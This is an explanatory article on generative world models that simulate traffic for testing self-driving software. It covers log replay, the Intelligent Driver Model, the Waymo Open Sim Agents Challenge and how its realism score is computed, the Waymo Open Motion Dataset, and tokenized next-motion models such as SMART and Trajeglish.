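# Generative world models for traffic simulation and how well they match real traffic

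## What a generative traffic model simulates

A generative traffic model is a program, trained on recordings of real driving, that produces the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians over a road map. Developers of self-driving vehicles use such models to test their software without putting it on a road. The software drives one simulated vehicle, the tested vehicle, and the model moves the other road users, which researchers call simulated agents. Researchers often call the model a world model because it generates what happens next around the tested vehicle. Two older techniques, playing back recorded movements and moving the other cars by hand-written rules, are still widely used. Much of the case for training a model on data comes from the flaws of these two techniques.

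Suppose a recording shows a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk with another car close behind. Engineers change the software so that the self-driving car brakes a little earlier, then run the new version through the same scene. The car behind keeps its recorded speed and drives through the self-driving car. The simulator reports a rear-end crash, although a real driver would very probably have braked too.

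In log replay, every other road user repeats its recorded path, whatever the tested vehicle does. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tested vehicle that brakes slightly and is hit by the car behind it, a false collision that the paper attributes to simulation drift. Drift is the difference in position, speed or heading between the tested vehicle in the recording and in the simulation. With no drift, replay reproduces the recorded traffic exactly. As drift grows, the other drivers are still reacting to what the vehicle did in the recording rather than to what it does in the simulation.

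Bergamini and colleagues tested one planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the vehicle's path, first against replayed traffic and then against cars steered by a neural network. The planner had 60 rear collisions under replay and 2 against the learned cars. Some of the 60 were real faults, in which the planner sat still at a green light and the replayed car behind ran into it. Cases in which the planner was too passive rose from 32 under replay to 124 with the learned cars, a larger increase than the drop in rear collisions could explain. When the researchers looked through the scenes, they found that the planner would not pull away at a junction while the cars around it stood still. This fault did not show up in replay because those cars always moved off, as they had in the recording. The figure of 124 should be treated with some caution, since the network that steered the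 other cars had the same habit of waiting.

Replayed drivers don't brake or give way for the tested vehicle, so they behave recklessly towards it. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) concluded that replay heavily overestimates how aggressive real drivers are. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) took 2,636 recorded scenes, gave the tested vehicle a different but drivable path in each, and replayed everyone else. The tested vehicle collided with at least one replayed road user in 83.46% of the scenes. The benchmark used paths chosen to conflict with the recorded traffic, so this is the failure rate once a conflict exists. New software would meet far fewer conflicts in ordinary testing.

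### Drivers that follow a formula

The obvious repair is to give the other cars a rule for reacting. Rule-based simulators work this way. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey of the field, name SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA as popular examples. The best-known rule for following another car is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. Its equations appear in a study of jams on German freeways, *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, by Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing. The formula sets a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car in front, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which that gap is closing:

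$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^* = s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, $a$ the maximum acceleration, $b$ a comfortable rate of braking, $T$ the time gap the driver keeps to the car ahead, and $s_0$ the distance between bumpers at a standstill. The exponent $\delta$, which Treiber and colleagues set to 4, controls how the acceleration falls as the car nears $v_0$. On an empty road the car speeds up to $v_0$, and the last term in the brackets slows it as the actual gap $s$ shrinks towards the desired gap $s^*$. With their value of 1.6 seconds for $T$, a car doing 10 metres a second behind another at the same speed has a desired gap of 16 metres plus $s_0$.

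The squared term matters most in an emergency. Suppose a car must brake at 3 metres per second squared to stop short of a stationary obstacle. When a car approaches fast, the formula's braking is roughly the square of the required rate divided by $b$. Treiber and colleagues set $b$ to 1.67, so the car brakes at about 5.4. Braking harder than necessary lets the car regain its margin, which makes the model collision-free. The model also did well at its original purpose. By changing only $T$ from place to place, Treiber and colleagues reproduced the general pattern of every kind of jam in their freeway data.

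On a city street, though, a driver who always brakes in time is a poor test of a vehicle that cuts in. Montali and colleagues call such drivers overly accommodating. In *Waymax*, Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) trained a planner among them by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road). The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths and used IDM only to adjust their speed. The trained planner crashed in 6.5% of runs among IDM cars and in 25.15% of runs among replayed ones. Replay does produce false crashes, but a planner trained against replay crashed in only 8.67% of replayed runs, so false crashes alone cannot explain the increase. The researchers think the planner had learned to exploit the IDM cars, which stop for the tested vehicle and so gave it little reason to learn to avoid collisions itself.

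An IDM car can also fail to give way at a junction, because it reacts only to the vehicle in front of it. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested one planner in a set of hard eight-second scenes, with the surrounding cars either replayed from recordings, driven by IDM or moved by a learned model. The rate of collisions with the tested vehicle was 2.33% with IDM, 1.53% with replay and 1.45% with the learned model, and the paper attributes IDM's higher rate to its late reactions in complex scenes. IDM also produced the least varied movement of the three. Another problem is that IDM cars leave larger gaps than the recorded drivers did. To avoid this, *AETHER* (2026), a testbed that uses IDM for the surrounding cars, makes two vehicles ignore each other as long as both stay within a metre of their recorded positions.

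### Sampling a future for everyone at once

A generative model replaces the formula with a probability distribution learned from recordings. Montali and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo define the task as conditional generation. The model receives a map, the traffic lights and about one second of all road users' movement, then samples what they might do next. The team built a public benchmark for this task, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC). Under the current rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, entrants submit 32 eight-second futures for each starting scene.

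Each simulated future, or rollout, is joint, meaning that it contains the paths of all the road users together. If one car takes a gap, the car that might have taken it waits. The model has to produce many rollouts because one second of history rarely determines what happens next. For example, a car that slows towards a junction may turn or go straight on. The recordings contain only one outcome for each history, which makes the distribution of possible futures hard to learn and harder to check.

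WOSAC accepts only models that divide the joint future in a particular way:

$$p\left(S^{\text{tested}}_{1:T},\,S^{\text{others}}_{1:T}\mid c\right)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi\left(S^{\text{tested}}_{t}\mid s_{<t},c\right)\;q\left(S^{\text{others}}_{t}\mid s_{<t},c\right)$$

The symbol $c$ is the starting information, and $s_{<t}$ contains the positions of all road users before step $t$. The policy $\pi$ is the tested vehicle's driving software, treated as choosing the vehicle's next position, and $q$ is the model of all other road users. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so $T = 80$ covers eight seconds. At each step, both factors depend on the same past but not on each other's current move. Their results then become part of the past for the next step.

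This division lets one simulator test many versions of the software. A developer can replace $\pi$ with a new release, keep $q$ unchanged, and run the old and new releases through the same starting scenes with the same model of other drivers. A network that generated the tested vehicle and its neighbours together would have no separate part to replace with the new software. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a model that controls every vehicle can arrange the neighbours around a move it has already planned for the tested vehicle, and so avoid collisions that outside software would have.

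The rule does not specify how $q$ works internally. SimNet moved each road user separately, based on where all of them had been a moment before, while other designs generate the whole scene together.

The division does not make $q$ correct. The recordings show what other drivers did after the tested vehicle's actual move, but not what they would have done after a different one. A model has to infer this from other scenes in which somebody did brake early. Rahmani and colleagues call this gap arguably the most fundamental difficulty for models of several interacting road users. Such a simulator may look highly realistic while the tested vehicle keeps to its recorded path, but produce drivers who fail to brake once it leaves that path.

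Running the product step by step is a closed loop: each step starts from positions that the simulation itself produced. In open loop, a model predicts a future from recorded history, and its predictions never feed back into its input. Motion forecasting, which predicts where road users will be a few seconds from now, is usually open-loop. A simulator for testing needs the closed loop because new software will do things that the recording does not contain, but small errors then feed back and accumulate. Other road users do not necessarily react in a closed loop. In the nuPlan benchmark, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes, the tested vehicle can drive freely in closed loop among log-replay cars, which follow their recorded paths whatever it does, so the car behind can drive through it. For closed-loop runs, nuPlan therefore also offers IDM cars, which adjust their speed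 to the vehicle ahead.

### Boxes instead of camera images

These simulations represent each road user as a box with a position, heading, size and type (vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian). Montali and colleagues chose boxes to limit computation, and they assume that perception software has already turned sensor readings into boxes. The simulation can therefore test how a vehicle plans its path around a pedestrian, but not whether its cameras would miss the pedestrian at dusk. WOSAC also keeps box sizes fixed during a rollout and leaves out road users who come into view after the start. A simulator of whole trips, such as Waymo's SceneDiffuser++, has to generate new arrivals and changing traffic lights as well.

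Another family of models generates the sensor data itself. GAIA-1 and GAIA-2, which Rahmani and colleagues discuss, produce video of a drive. Image rendering can also be combined with a driving model. *AETHER* renders images of a reconstructed scene while IDM moves the cars in it, so even a photorealistic test needs a model of how people drive. City mobility models work at a much larger scale, simulating which trips people make and when, but not how a car moves within its lane.

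### The recordings behind the models

Much of the public research on simulated agents uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD). *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes 574 hours of driving over 1,750 kilometres of road in six US cities, divided into 103,354 segments of 20 seconds. Each segment includes the bounding box of every road user in view, at ten steps a second. For WOSAC, Waymo takes 9.1-second clips, often overlapping, from these segments, with 486,995 for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing. Each clip has 11 steps of history and 80 of future. A simulator must move up to 128 road users in each clip, including the tested vehicle.

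Cars mostly go straight at a constant speed, so instead of sampling clips at random, Waymo searched a far larger archive for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, hard accelerations, close approaches, and encounters between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. These clips are well suited to learning how road users interact. But a model that matched WOMD perfectly would produce such encounters more often than ordinary driving does, so its crash rate per mile would not directly estimate the real one.

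An automatic labelling system drew the boxes after the drives, using the laser scans from before and after each moment to produce smooth tracks. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, argue that the smoothing removes some of the abrupt movements that matter most. They filmed driverless taxis in and around Phoenix from a helicopter in January 2023, and compared how the taxis left traffic lights, followed other cars and changed lanes with the behaviour in WOMD. In all three situations the Phoenix behaviour fell outside WOMD's range. WOMD had too few short headways (the time gaps between one vehicle and the next) and too few abrupt decelerations.

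The researchers acknowledge that smoothing is only one of several possible causes. WOMD has held the same segments since 2021, robotaxi software has changed since then, and one sunny corridor in Phoenix differs from a mixture of cities. Whatever the cause, traffic in a simulator that matches WOMD may still be calmer than traffic on today's streets. The researchers also cite a finding that 71.7% of the traffic-light states in the raw data are unknown or missing.

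### What it can mean to match real traffic

Whether log replay or a learned simulator matches real traffic better depends on which property a developer cares about. In the SimNet tests, replayed cars had no position error because they followed their recorded paths exactly, but they hit a stationary car placed in their path every time. The learned cars were on average 3 metres from their recorded positions after five seconds, but they avoided the stationary car in 97% of scenes.

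Researchers most often check ordinary motion, meaning whether simulated road users match the speeds, turns and spacings of recorded ones over a few seconds. WOSAC's realism score measures this by averaging how probable the recorded behaviour is under the simulated behaviour. Long runs need separate evidence because a model can keep a scene plausible for eight seconds but not for a minute, by which time cars have left the original scene and others should have arrived.

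The opening example needs simulated road users that respond when the tested vehicle departs from its recording, and a simulation's closeness to the recording cannot show that they do. The frequency of crashes is even harder to get right. Real crashes are so rare that a model could produce far too many of them with little effect on an average over ordinary driving, yet crash frequency is the number a developer most needs to estimate safety. It is also hard to measure, because noise in the boxes makes some road users overlap even in the recordings. When Fu and colleagues replayed the recordings, the tested vehicle "collided" in 0.61% of runs.

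A tester may ask for deliberately dangerous behaviour, such as a car that cuts in sharply. Recordings seldom contain such behaviour, so the simulation doesn't have to match how often it occurs. Instead, the behaviour must be something a person could have done, and it must leave the tested vehicle a fair chance to avoid the crash.

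## How simulated traffic is scored against recorded driving

Waymo calls a simulator realistic when the futures it produces from a starting scene have the same distribution as those real traffic would produce. This is hard to check because each recording contains only one real future, while the simulator can produce any number.

Suppose that 70% of drivers who slow towards a certain junction go straight on and 30% turn. If one recording shows a car turning, a simulator that usually sends the car straight on is not necessarily wrong. A tester can calculate the probability of the turn in the simulator, called the likelihood of the recorded outcome, and average it over many recordings. Montali and colleagues call such measures point-to-distribution because they compare one recorded point with a distribution of simulated ones.

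A simulator should be scored by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the recorded cars did. Suppose 70% of recorded cars go straight at a junction and 30% turn. A simulator that goes straight in 70% of its runs has an average log probability of $0.7\log 0.7+0.3\log 0.3\approx-0.61$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.54. One that goes straight in 95% of its runs scores better on the cars that go straight but much worse on those that turn, and its average corresponds to 0.39. One that splits its runs evenly gets 0.50. No split scores higher than the true one, so one recorded future per scene is enough as long as there are many scenes.

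One way to score simulated traffic is to pool all the recorded speeds in a dataset and all the simulated speeds, then compare the two distributions. Montali and colleagues found that this comparison had limited sensitivity in their experiments. A simulator could match the overall mix of speeds while giving the high speeds to the wrong cars. Studies of whole trips do compare pooled distributions, often with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

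### Why distance from the recording is not the main measure

Many earlier studies used average displacement error (ADE), the distance between a road user's simulated and recorded positions at the same moment, averaged over the run. ADE is easy to compute and picture. But if the recorded car turned and the simulated car went straight, ADE is large even though going straight was an ordinary choice.

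Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, object to using average displacement error (ADE) as a training signal. They argue that once a simulated car has left its recorded path and got into a dangerous situation, abruptly returning to that path may not be the most realistic move.

A more forgiving version of average displacement error (ADE), called minADE, uses only the rollout closest to the recording, so the other rollouts don't affect it, however unrealistic they are. Among the entries to the 2023 challenge, Montali and colleagues found that those with a lower minADE tended to have a higher realism score, while ADE showed no such trend. The winner, MVTE, had a higher realism score than MTR+++, even though its ADE was 3.9 metres and MTR+++'s was 2.1 metres. MVTE picked one of three trained models at random for each rollout to vary its futures, and varied futures lie further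 from any single recording on average.

Other simple measures also have problems. A simulator can reach a collision rate of zero by leaving every car parked. Progress towards a destination would be a reasonable measure, but the recordings do not show where the drivers wanted to go.

### From 32 rollouts to one number

Entrants upload only simulated positions and headings, not their model's probabilities, because some generative models can produce samples but cannot compute how likely a given future is. Waymo instead estimates the probabilities from the 32 samples.

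WOSAC reduces the motion in each rollout to a few features, such as speed or the distance to the nearest other road user, and scores each feature separately. Counting the rollouts that reproduce the recording would not work, because no rollout would match every number in it. A scene can contain 128 road users, each with three coordinates and a heading at 80 steps, for a total of 40,960 numbers.

Take one car and its speed. The 32 rollouts of 80 steps give about 2,560 simulated speeds. The scoring program sorts them into bins (Ahmadi and colleagues give the number as 20) and treats the share in each bin as that bin's probability:

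$$\hat p_{a,j}(k)=\frac{n_{a,j}(k)+\epsilon}{\sum_{k'}\left[n_{a,j}(k')+\epsilon\right]}$$

Here $a$ is the road user, $j$ the feature, and $n_{a,j}(k)$ the number of simulated values in bin $k$. Montali and colleagues set the constant $\epsilon$ to 0.1. Without it, an empty bin would have a probability of zero, and one recorded value in that bin would make the logarithm minus infinity.

The program then finds the bin $k^*_{a,j,t}$ that contains the recorded speed at each step $t$, and takes the negative logarithm of its probability:

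$$\mathrm{NLL}_{a,j,t}=-\log \hat p_{a,j}\left(k^*_{a,j,t}\right)$$

Probabilities are at most 1, so their logarithms are zero or negative, and the minus sign turns them into a penalty. A low negative log-likelihood is good. WOSAC then averages the penalties, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm, so that a high score is good. In the form that Ahmadi and colleagues give, the average covers the set $V$ of all pairs of road user and time step that count towards the evaluation:

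$$m_j=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(a,t)\in V}\mathrm{NLL}_{a,j,t}\right)=\left[\prod_{(a,t)\in V}\hat p_{a,j}\left(k^*_{a,j,t}\right)\right]^{1/|V|}$$

The right-hand side is a geometric mean, so $m_j$ falls sharply when a simulator gives any one recorded value a very low probability. If it gives the recorded speed a probability of 0.5 at one step and 0.02 at another, the penalties are 0.69 and 3.91, which average 2.30. $m_j$ is therefore 0.1, while the ordinary average of the two probabilities is 0.26.

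The last step is a weighted mean over the features and a plain mean over the $N$ scenes, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1:

$$\text{realism score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}w_j\,m_{i,j}$$

WOSAC averages logarithms within each scene, then undoes the logarithm before averaging over scenes. The argument that the true split always scores best holds for an average of logarithms, so under WOSAC an inaccurate simulator can score higher. If every scene held one car and one yes-or-no feature, the simulator that went straight 95% of the time would score 0.68 on average and the accurate one 0.58. The distortion shrinks as scenes contain more road users, because more of the averaging is then done on logarithms.

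WOSAC scores each road user against its own histogram, so it compares a cyclist's recorded speeds with that cyclist's simulated speeds. It scores the tested vehicle in the same way as other road users. Waymo's *Scenario Generation* contest instead pools all the road users in a scene, because the order of the generated road users need not match the recording.

### The ten features and their weights

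The current features fall into three groups: how each road user moves, how close it comes to others, and how it stays on the map. The weights below come from *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which lists the 2025 version of the score in full.

| Group | Feature | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Linear speed | Distance moved in one step | 0.05 |
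| Motion | Linear acceleration | Change in speed between steps | 0.05 |
| Motion | Angular speed | Change in heading between steps | 0.05 |
| Motion | Angular acceleration | Change in angular speed between steps | 0.05 |
| Interaction | Collision | Whether the road user hits another | 0.25 |
| Interaction | Distance to nearest road user | Gap in metres, negative if the shapes overlap | 0.10 |
| Interaction | Time to collision | Seconds until a vehicle hits the one it is following, at constant speeds | 0.10 |
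| Map | Off-road | Whether the road user leaves the drivable area | 0.25 |
| Map | Distance to road edge | Metres to the edge, negative inside the road | 0.05 |
| Map | Traffic-light violation | Whether a vehicle passes a red light | 0.05 |

Motion features make up 0.20 of the total weight, interaction features 0.45 and map features 0.35. These weights are a design choice. Montali and colleagues set the original ones by hand, and doubled those for collisions and leaving the road to promote safety. Each of these two features now has five times the weight of speed, and together they account for half the total.

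Several definitions are deliberately simplified. WOSAC uses speed rather than velocity because velocity in map coordinates would depend on which way a city's streets run. Speed doesn't distinguish reversing from driving forwards, which Montali and colleagues accept because reversing is rare. Time to collision applies only when one vehicle is following another, which the program determines from their headings and sideways offset.

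Collision and off-road each have one value per rollout, which records whether the event happened at any moment in the eight seconds, regardless of how long it lasted. Each histogram therefore has 32 entries and two bins.

SMART-R1, a strong entry introduced in the 2025 paper, scored 0.7858 in total. Motion contributed 0.099 of a possible 0.20, interaction 0.365 of 0.45, and the map features 0.322 of 0.35. The model lost most of its points on continuous features, such as speed and distance, while it scored 0.97 on collision and 0.96 on off-road.

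### A collision in 2 rollouts, and in 20

Suppose a scene has one scored car, which hits nothing in the recording but has a collision in 2 of the 32 simulated rollouts. The simulated probability of the recorded outcome, no collision, is then 30/32, or 0.9375. With a weight of 0.25, the collision feature adds 0.234 to the total score, 0.016 less than the maximum.

If the car instead collides in 20 of the 32 rollouts, the probability of no collision is 12/32, or 0.375. The feature then adds 0.094, and the loss is 0.156, ten times the loss in the previous case. Smoothing has little effect here. Emerge Lab, the research group behind the driving simulator PufferDrive, uses a smoothing constant of 0.001 for yes-or-no features in its version of the scoring code, which changes both probabilities by less than 0.0001.

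Scenes usually contain more than one car, and a collision usually involves two of them. In a scene with ten scored road users, suppose two hit each other in the colliding rollouts and the other eight never hit anything. The geometric mean over all ten is 0.987 with 2 colliding rollouts and 0.822 with 20, so the losses are 0.003 and 0.045. Averaging over ten road users makes both losses smaller, but the second is now fourteen times the first.

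These figures cover only the collision feature. A collision would also change the distance to the nearest road user, and probably the speeds and accelerations, so the total would fall somewhat further.

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse copied collision-free recordings 32 times to serve as rollouts, then marked one collision in every rollout and changed nothing else. The total score fell from 0.82 to 0.57, losing the collision feature's entire 0.25 contribution. Marking many collisions in a single rollout barely changed the total.

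If the recorded car did collide, the simulator with more collisions scores higher. The one with 20 colliding rollouts gets 0.625 on the feature, and the one with 2 gets 0.0625. This is correct for a measure of how well a simulator matches real traffic, provided the recorded collision actually happened.

### Why the recording does not score 1

A submission made of 32 copies of the recording itself scores well below 1, even though no simulation could match the recording more closely.

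The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) pools the values from all 80 steps before building the histogram, so even a simulation that exactly matches the recording can score below 1. For example, suppose that in both the simulation and the recording, a car waits at a light for four seconds and then drives at a steady 5 metres a second for another four, ignoring the moment of acceleration. Half of the simulated speeds fall in the bin for zero and half in the bin for 5. The recorded speed therefore has a probability of 0.5 at every step, and the geometric mean is also 0.5. A car that spent equal time in four speed bins would score 0.25.

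In general, if a recorded road user spends a fraction $f_k$ of its time in bin $k$, a perfect copy scores

$$m_{\text{copy}}=\exp\left(\sum_k f_k\log f_k\right)$$

apart from the small effect of smoothing. Only a road user who stays in one bin throughout reaches 1. By the same mathematics as in the junction example, no other set of simulated speeds can do better for that road user, so a copy of the recording gives a practical upper limit. The limit depends on how much the recorded speeds vary, and so on which scenes are in the test.

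Building a separate histogram for each time step would remove the effect. All 32 copies would agree with the recording at every step, and the score would be 1 except for smoothing. Montali and colleagues decided against this because a simulator would have to reproduce each behaviour at the moment it occurred in the recording. A driver who brakes half a second later than in the recording may be just as realistic.

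Collision and off-road have one value per rollout, so a copy of the recording scores 1 on them, but it falls short on features that change over time. In Emerge Lab's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, a re-implementation of the score, 32 copies of the recording scored 0.832 on 229 scenes chosen to contain no collisions or off-road driving. The copies scored 0.606 on the motion group of features, 0.846 on the interaction group and 0.961 on the map group. Emerge Lab's version has no traffic-light feature, so 0.832 is not the exact ceiling for today's leaderboard, but an entry that scores 0.79 is clearly much less than 0.21 below its ceiling.

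### Reference points from the 2023 challenge

The first WOSAC competition ran from 16 March to 23 May 2023 and received 24 test submissions from ten teams. Montali and colleagues also scored some deliberately crude simulators and the recording itself. The table gives their total scores and their scores on four of the nine features then used, as corrected in December 2023.

| Simulator | Speed | Collision | Off-road | Time to collision | Total |
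|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.287 | 0.734 | 0.155 |
| Constant velocity | 0.074 | 0.345 | 0.455 | 0.737 | 0.287 |
| MVTE, the winner | 0.445 | 0.893 | 0.908 | 0.832 | 0.645 |
| The recording, copied 32 times | 0.561 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.722 |

The random simulator places every road user at a random point in a small area beside the tested vehicle at each step, so they all overlap. The constant-velocity simulator keeps each road user at its last recorded speed and heading. It predicts only one future, so all of a car's simulated speeds fall in one bin. Once the real car speeds up or slows down enough to leave that bin, its recorded speed has a probability close to zero, which the logarithm penalizes heavily. This simulator's speed score is therefore only 0.074. Adding random noise to its paths raised the total score from 0.287 to 0.324, although the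 noise isn't based on any knowledge of driving.

Varying the rollouts also improved a learned model's score. Montali and colleagues had Wayformer, a motion-prediction network, replan ten times a second. It scored 0.338 when all 32 rollouts followed its most probable path for each road user, and 0.421 when the rollouts sampled paths according to their probabilities.

Time to collision separates the simulators much less than the other features. Even random positions scored 0.734, against 0.881 for the recording, probably because most road users at most moments are not following anyone, which even a bad simulator can get right. In 2023, MVTE came within 0.01 of the recording on angular acceleration but scored about 0.1 below it on both collision and distance to the nearest road user.

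### Scores from different years are not comparable

During the 2023 competition, three of these simulators had different totals: 0.163 for random positions, 0.238 for constant velocity and 0.517 for MVTE. The competition's final results are based on the leaderboard from before 5 December 2023, which Waymo keeps on its *Sim Agents (v0)* page. On that date, Waymo began calculating collisions and off-road driving more accurately. MVTE's total rose by 0.128 without any change to its simulated traffic, a far larger increase than most new models have achieved since.

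For 2024, Waymo changed two more calculations. It used smoother estimates of speed and acceleration, which made the motion features more precise. It also changed the collision check to represent road users as capsules, which have rounded ends, instead of rectangular boxes. Boxes have sharp corners that real cars lack, so two boxes can overlap when the real cars would have passed without touching.

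The 2025 version added the traffic-light feature and limited the time-to-collision feature to vehicles, where it had previously also covered pedestrians and cyclists. Collisions and road departures had twice the weight of the other features in 2023, and now have five times the weight of the motion features.

Waymo does not update old leaderboards when it changes the scoring method, so a model that scored 0.76 one year may be as good as, or better than, one that scored 0.78 the next. To compare them, someone has to run the older model again and score its rollouts with the newer code. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* does this for SMART, an earlier model, which scores 0.7814 under the 2025 rules.

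Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but the leaderboards remain open to new entries. Researchers can submit to the test set up to three times in any 30 days, and the 2025 version of the score still applies.

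## Predicting each road user's next movement as a token

Many of the strongest entries on Waymo's leaderboard generate traffic much as a language model generates text. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of text fragments called tokens. It gives each token a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In a tokenized traffic model, the tokens are short pieces of motion, such as moving four metres forward in half a second while turning two degrees to the left. At each step, the model gives every token a probability for each road user, picks one token per road user, and moves them all.

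If half the recorded cars at a fork go left and half go right, a network that outputs a position directly and minimizes its average squared error will predict a path down the middle, into the divider. A network that assigns probabilities to a list of possible movements can avoid this by giving each branch a probability of 0.5.

Waymo's *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to driving, forecasting how pairs of road users will interact. Its vocabulary is a grid of 169 tokens, with 13 possible steps along each of two axes. *Trajeglish* (Philion, Peng and Fidler, 2023), from NVIDIA and the University of Toronto, instead drew its vocabulary from recordings, and it simulated whole scenes. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) combined MotionLM's half-second step with Trajeglish's way of building a vocabulary. Several later models, including RLFTSim (Ahmadi and colleagues),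 start from a trained SMART model.

### Building the vocabulary

SMART cuts all the recorded paths into half-second pieces and expresses each one relative to the road user's position and heading at the start of the piece. A car driving north in Phoenix and one driving east in San Francisco can therefore share a token. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians have separate vocabularies.

Philion and colleagues select the tokens with an algorithm they call k-disks. It adds a random recorded movement to the vocabulary, discards every recorded movement within a small distance $\epsilon$ of it, and repeats with the remaining movements until the vocabulary is full. Discarding nearby movements keeps ordinary straight driving from filling the vocabulary.

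The distance has to account for heading as well as position, so Philion and colleagues compare the corners of the two boxes:

$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\lVert A_m-B_m\rVert$$

Here $A_m$ and $B_m$ are the positions of the same corner, such as the front left, in the two boxes. If a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide has the right centre but points one degree off, each corner is about 4 centimetres out of place, although the distance between centres is zero.

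Trajeglish uses steps of a tenth of a second. With 384 tokens, Philion and colleagues measured an average rounding error of 1.2 centimetres for k-disks and 6.1 centimetres for k-means, a standard clustering method that they ran on positions alone. A grid over position and heading had an error of 14.1 centimetres. They also found that 384 tokens were enough to keep rounding from making recorded cars overlap when they had not before.

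### Turning a recording into tokens

To train the model, the designers have to convert each recording into a sequence of tokens. For each half second, the program picks the token that ends closest to the recorded box. Small errors could add up if the program measured each piece from the recorded position. For example, if the best token always fell 3 centimetres short, a car that replayed the tokens would be 48 centimetres behind after 16 of them.

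SMART therefore measures each piece from where the previous token ended. The second token then has to cover the 3 centimetres missing from the first, and the program can pick a slightly longer token to do so. The total error stays about the size of one rounding error.

SMART's designers also add deliberate mistakes to the training data. The program sometimes picks one of the next-closest tokens instead of the closest one and continues from that slightly wrong position, which gives the model examples of a car getting back on course. This only partly prepares a model for its own mistakes. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) reports that errors in learned step-by-step simulators compound over 60 seconds, causing vehicles to collide and drive off the road.

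### The map and the three kinds of attention

SMART also turns the map into tokens, cutting lanes into pieces of at most 5 metres and matching each piece to one of 1,024 road tokens. During training, the part of the network that processes the map also predicts which road piece follows another, which teaches it how lanes connect.

Rounding the map into road tokens loses some detail. When Wu and colleagues trained and tested on Waymo's data, the tokens lowered the interaction score from 0.827 to 0.807, which they attribute to the loss of fine geometry. When they trained on nuPlan recordings and tested on Waymo's, the tokens raised the score from 0.593 to 0.696, which suggests that some of the lost detail was particular to one dataset's maps.

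A transformer then combines the information. Its basic operation, attention, updates the vector of numbers that represents one item by adding a weighted average of vectors from other items:

$$e_i' = e_i+\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_{ij},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_{ij})}{\sum_{j'}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{ij'})}$$

This is a simplified form. The network computes $q_i$ from the road user it is updating, and $k_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ from item $j$ and its position relative to $i$. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1, and training determines which items get large ones. SMART applies attention to three sets of items:

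- **Time.** The items are the same road user's earlier tokens, which show, for example, that a car has been slowing for two seconds.
- **Map.** The items are nearby road pieces, which show where the lane bends or splits.
- **Other road users.** The items are the current tokens of road users within 50 metres, which show that the car ahead has begun to brake.

The 7-million-parameter version of SMART repeats this sequence six times. The last layer outputs one number per token in the vocabulary, which the program converts into probabilities.

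Attention between road users strongly affects how well these models handle collisions. *BehaviorGPT* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a related model with the same three kinds of attention, scored 0.941 on WOSAC's collision feature with this attention and 0.699 without it. Removing it from MotionLM raised the share of forecasts with overlapping road users from 2.9% to 4.0%.

### The training loss

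The model learns by predicting the recorded token at every step of every recording. Let $z^i_t$ be the token that matches road user $i$'s recorded motion at step $t$, $s_{<t}$ everyone's past and $c$ the map and other starting information. The loss is the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\log p_\theta\left(z^i_t\mid s_{<t},c\right)$$

WOSAC uses the same logarithmic penalty, so a model again gets the lowest average when its probabilities match the true frequencies. During training with this loss alone, a model always predicts from the recorded past, never from its own output. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024) improves SMART by training it further on its own rollouts.

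### One car at a junction

WOSAC's eight seconds take 16 half-second tokens, so each road user makes 16 choices per rollout. Suppose a car approaches a junction at 8 metres a second, and the model gives these probabilities, which are invented, for its next half second:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Straight on, 4.0 m (same speed) | 0.40 |
| Straight on, 3.8 m (slowing gently) | 0.25 |
| 3.7 m, beginning to turn right | 0.18 |
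| Straight on, 3.2 m (braking hard) | 0.08 |
| Straight on, 4.2 m (speeding up) | 0.04 |
| The other 2,043 tokens together | 0.05 |

If the program samples from the token probabilities, the car begins to turn in about 6 of the 32 rollouts. Its new heading becomes part of the past motion used for the next prediction, which then favours more turning, so the car usually completes the turn. If the program always took the most probable token, the car would go straight on at the same speed in all 32 rollouts, and the tested vehicle would never meet a turning car.

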